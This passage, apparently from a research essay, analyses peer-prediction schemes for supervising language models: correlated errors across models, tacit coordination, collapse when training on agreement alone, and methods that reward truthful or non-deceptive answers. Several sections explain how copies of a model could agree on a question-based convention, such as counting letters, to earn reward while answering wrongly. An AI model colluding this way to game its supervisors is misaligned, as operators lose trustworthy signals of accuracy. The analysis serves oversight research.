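| Both follow a convention | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The constant answer now earns nothing. (Two players who both reported the opposite of what they believed would still earn 0.18, but a few questions with known answers would expose them.)

Players who cannot see each other's reports cannot copy them, which makes their agreement more informative. When two honest players agree this way, they are right 64/68 = 94% of the time, compared with 80% when one copies the other.

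Players who cannot observe each other can still coordinate on a convention, because both can see the question. Suppose both say yes whenever the question contains an even number of letters, which is true of half of all questions and has nothing to do with the right answer. They earn 0.50, and the answers they agree on are right half the time. If one player follows the convention, the other earns 0 by answering honestly.

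The separated provers in the colouring test could also make a plan in advance, but every plan failed the verifier's test at least one time in twelve. In peer prediction, the players only have to agree with each other.

### Cheap signals and trusted checks

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed that this problem is general. A student grading an essay can judge the argument, which takes work, or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. These superficial signals may have little to do with the essay's quality, but other students will see the same ones. An operator who doesn't know how the different signals are distributed can't tell which of them students are reporting. Any such scheme therefore has situations in which honest, careful grading isn't the equilibrium that rewards everybody most. If careful grading takes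 effort, in some situations everybody does better by using a superficial signal.

They proposed having a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, check some of the answers. They also found that adding peer prediction makes these checks less effective.

To see why, suppose in the example that the effort of studying a question counts as a loss of 0.03 from a player's score, and that the trusted checker is always right. When the checker looks at an answer, the player is scored on agreement with the checker, which averages 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 for honest work and 0 for the convention. If unchecked answers all earn the same flat amount, honest work is worthwhile once the checker looks at 10% of answers, whatever the other players do. If unchecked answers earn the peer-prediction score, the convention still earns 0.50 on each of them. Honest players then earn more than players who follow the convention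 only if the checker looks at more than about 56% of answers.

Gao and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which covers every scheme they knew of that does not require knowing how the signals are distributed. They had also used the flat payment in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well.

Kong and Schoenebeck replied in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) with an approach based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much two reports have in common beyond what a low-effort signal already explains. In the example, the operator could compare questions that have an even number of letters only with each other. Players who follow the convention would then agree across questions 100% of the time and earn 0, while honest players would still earn 0.18. But the operator has to know that the letter count is the signal to condition on.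 Some of Kong and Schoenebeck's schemes also need information about the players' levels of expertise or effort, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes the approach as a partial solution.

### Copies of one model don't need to meet

Two copies of a language model can settle on the letter-counting convention without talking more easily than two strangers could, because the copies have the same weights and so notice the same features of a question and have the same habits. In a zero-sum game, a player at equilibrium loses nothing when its opponent knows its policy. When the game rewards agreement, knowing each other's policy lets both players gain while the operator loses.

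Suppose a model follows the convention on a random share *q* of questions and answers the rest honestly. Against a copy of itself, using the convention on one more question earns 0.5*q* on average, and being honest earns 0.18(1 − *q*). Training therefore pushes the model back toward honesty when *q* is below about 26%, and toward the convention when *q* is above that. Copies always share a convention, but two unrelated models would gain nothing from theirs unless they happened to have the same one.

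Rewarding agreement can go wrong even when the players are honest. Suppose two copies always report what they believe but are mistaken about the same 20% of questions. They agree every time and earn 0.50, as they would if they had colluded.

"Independent" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. If two runs of a model use separate random draws, their answers are independent once the question is fixed. Peer prediction usually needs the answers to be independent once the *right answer* is fixed, a much stronger condition. A model that always gets certain questions wrong meets the first condition but not the second, even if its runs are on separate servers and can't exchange messages.

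### How much different models have in common

Using different models gives only limited protection against agreement on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. On one set of benchmarks, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

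Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The study tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using their written answers and simple classifiers that read from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models of different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for models of the same family. With another type, the share was higher for models of different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

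These correlations give a similar result in the two-player example. If the players' mistakes are independent, 6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. That share rises to about 11% with a correlation of 0.26 and about 12% with a correlation of 0.36. A more accurate partner may help more than a less similar one.

Models can also coordinate on purpose without exchanging messages. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions on which players succeed by picking the same option. People do this by choosing focal points, options that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100 when the choice is any number up to 100. The models did about as well as people on one set of questions and worse on another, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups,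 and more reasoning didn't help.

When the instructions said to pick an option and didn't mention another player, the models matched each other more often than people did. This is probably the more important result for blind play, since it suggests that models have much in common even when they aren't trying to coordinate. That similarity could also weaken games with opposed players, such as the hidden-test game.

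### Training on agreement alone

Several training methods reward agreement without subtracting anything from the reward. A model answers the same question many times without seeing its other answers, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. These methods need no reference answers.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that only models specialised in mathematics improved with this reward. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, got better at science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged toward a single output. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse to the equilibrium in which everybody always says yes. The model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every prompt.

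Subtracting agreement across questions would remove the reward for a constant answer. It wouldn't help with a question that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, because the wrong answer would still match more of the other samples. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging exploration equally for all answers doesn't fix this either. It can keep the right answer among the samples, but it never changes which answer is most common.

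*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, arguing that training on majority votes can closely follow training on true answers even when many votes are wrong. On this account, errors are a problem when they have something in common across a whole batch of questions, since unrelated errors should largely cancel out.

### Peer prediction with language models

The main experiment that trains a language model on a peer-prediction score comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their scheme adds a third role, a small model called the expert:

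1. Several participants answer the same question separately.
2. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer, the target, is.
3. The expert reads another participant's answer, the source, and estimates again.
4. The source earns log P(target | source) − log P(target), so it does well if its answer made the target easier to predict.

Each participant takes a turn as the source for every target. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict where others will go wrong, while a wrong or empty answer does little to help predict a good one.

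Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of the Llama model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

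In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A lie does more damage to the prediction of a weak juror, who depends on the witness, than to that of a juror who can solve the case alone and hardly needs the witness.

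The results were much less good in other conditions:

- With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the score favoured deception once two of them were deceptive. A smaller expert usually still favoured honesty, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.
- Average scores followed accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56).
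- For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24.

In theory, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. But the proof covers only participants who report their own answer or alter it, which excludes a convention based on the question. In the example, honest reports score about 0.07 on this logarithmic scale, while the convention scores 0.69 if the expert has learned that the players always match but doesn't know why. An expert that knew about the letters would predict the target from the question alone, and the source would score zero. So a weak expert may be better at exposing one deceptive participant but worse at exposing a shared convention. The training experiment doesn't settle this, because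 the model learned from a fixed set of comparisons and had little chance to discover a convention through repeated play.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question, asking a model whether two responses are about the same source, such as the same document. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus 1. With an ideal judge, this gives the scores in the table above: 0.18 for honesty, 0 for a constant answer and 0.50 for a convention.

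When Robertson and Koyejo altered responses to fool the evaluation, this method still distinguished faithful pairs from problematic ones with an AUC above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC of judges that rated quality directly fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. The guarantee against manipulation assumes that the players share no random numbers, and Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that it can fail if players add "shared but unhelpful overlap".

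In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three models of about 7 billion parameters label another model's answers as correct or incorrect. For each pair of labellers, they made a two-by-two table of the shares of questions on which both said correct, both said incorrect, or the two disagreed in either direction. The reward depends on the table's determinant, which is the product of the two agreement shares minus the product of the two disagreement shares. In the example, honesty gives 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, a constant answer gives 0 and the convention gives 0.25.

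The method adjusts the labellers' probabilities without changing the models' weights. The labellers' majority vote reached 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 70.7% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The best competing methods reached 78.0% and 60.0%. But the best labeller scored 82.9% and 62.7% by itself, so part of the gain over those methods came from having a better model in the group.

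The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes that the labellers' judgments are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the models run separately. Separate runs make the judgments independent given the question, but not necessarily given the truth, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that this stronger assumption is false.

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped blind play and had three small models answer in turn, each reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems. Copying doesn't earn a bonus, because a model whose answer already predicts the reference gets a smaller update. It's less clear why the method works. Each earlier model trains on its own answer, with more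 weight when that answer was less helpful, which would seem to reinforce bad answers. Much of the gain may come from the last model, which trains on an answer it wrote after reading the others.

### Measuring and enforcing independence

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, replaces the second player with further runs of the first. If a rerun on the same question gives a different answer, the model loses 1 point. If it gives the same answer, the operator asks new questions until the model gives that answer again, and the model scores the number of new questions minus 1. A model that always gives the same answer repeats it on the first new question, so it scores 0. If the model makes new random mistakes on each run, an honest model in the example scores 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.36 on average.

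The weaker kind of independence is enough here, so the players can be copies of one model. But the score measures how much an answer depends on the question, and answers chosen by the letter-counting convention depend on it completely. The convention therefore scores 1, as does a model that makes the same mistakes every time.

An operator who has some of the correct answers can measure how much a group's errors overlap. Under a standard formula, *n* judges with an average correlation of φ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)φ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a φ of 0.39 for nine language-model judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three votes.

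Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. Suppose the models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The operator can then be sure of 6 shared errors without knowing any arithmetic. The other 4 stay hidden if the models are consistently wrong, for example if both say that 61 is more than 72 and not less. A model that has learned to be consistent will make mostly hidden errors, so this check gets weaker as models become more consistent.

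They also trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models both accept. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of questions and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets. Reading both models' activations worked no better than reading one model's, so the detector seems to recognise false claims without using any relationship between the models.

Trusted checks deal with conventions more directly, because an answer based on the number of letters in a question will fail half of the checks. They help less when the checker makes the same mistakes as the players. UK AISI points out that human judges have systematic biases that are correlated across people and over time. Players who learned those biases could agree with each other and with the checker on wrong answers.
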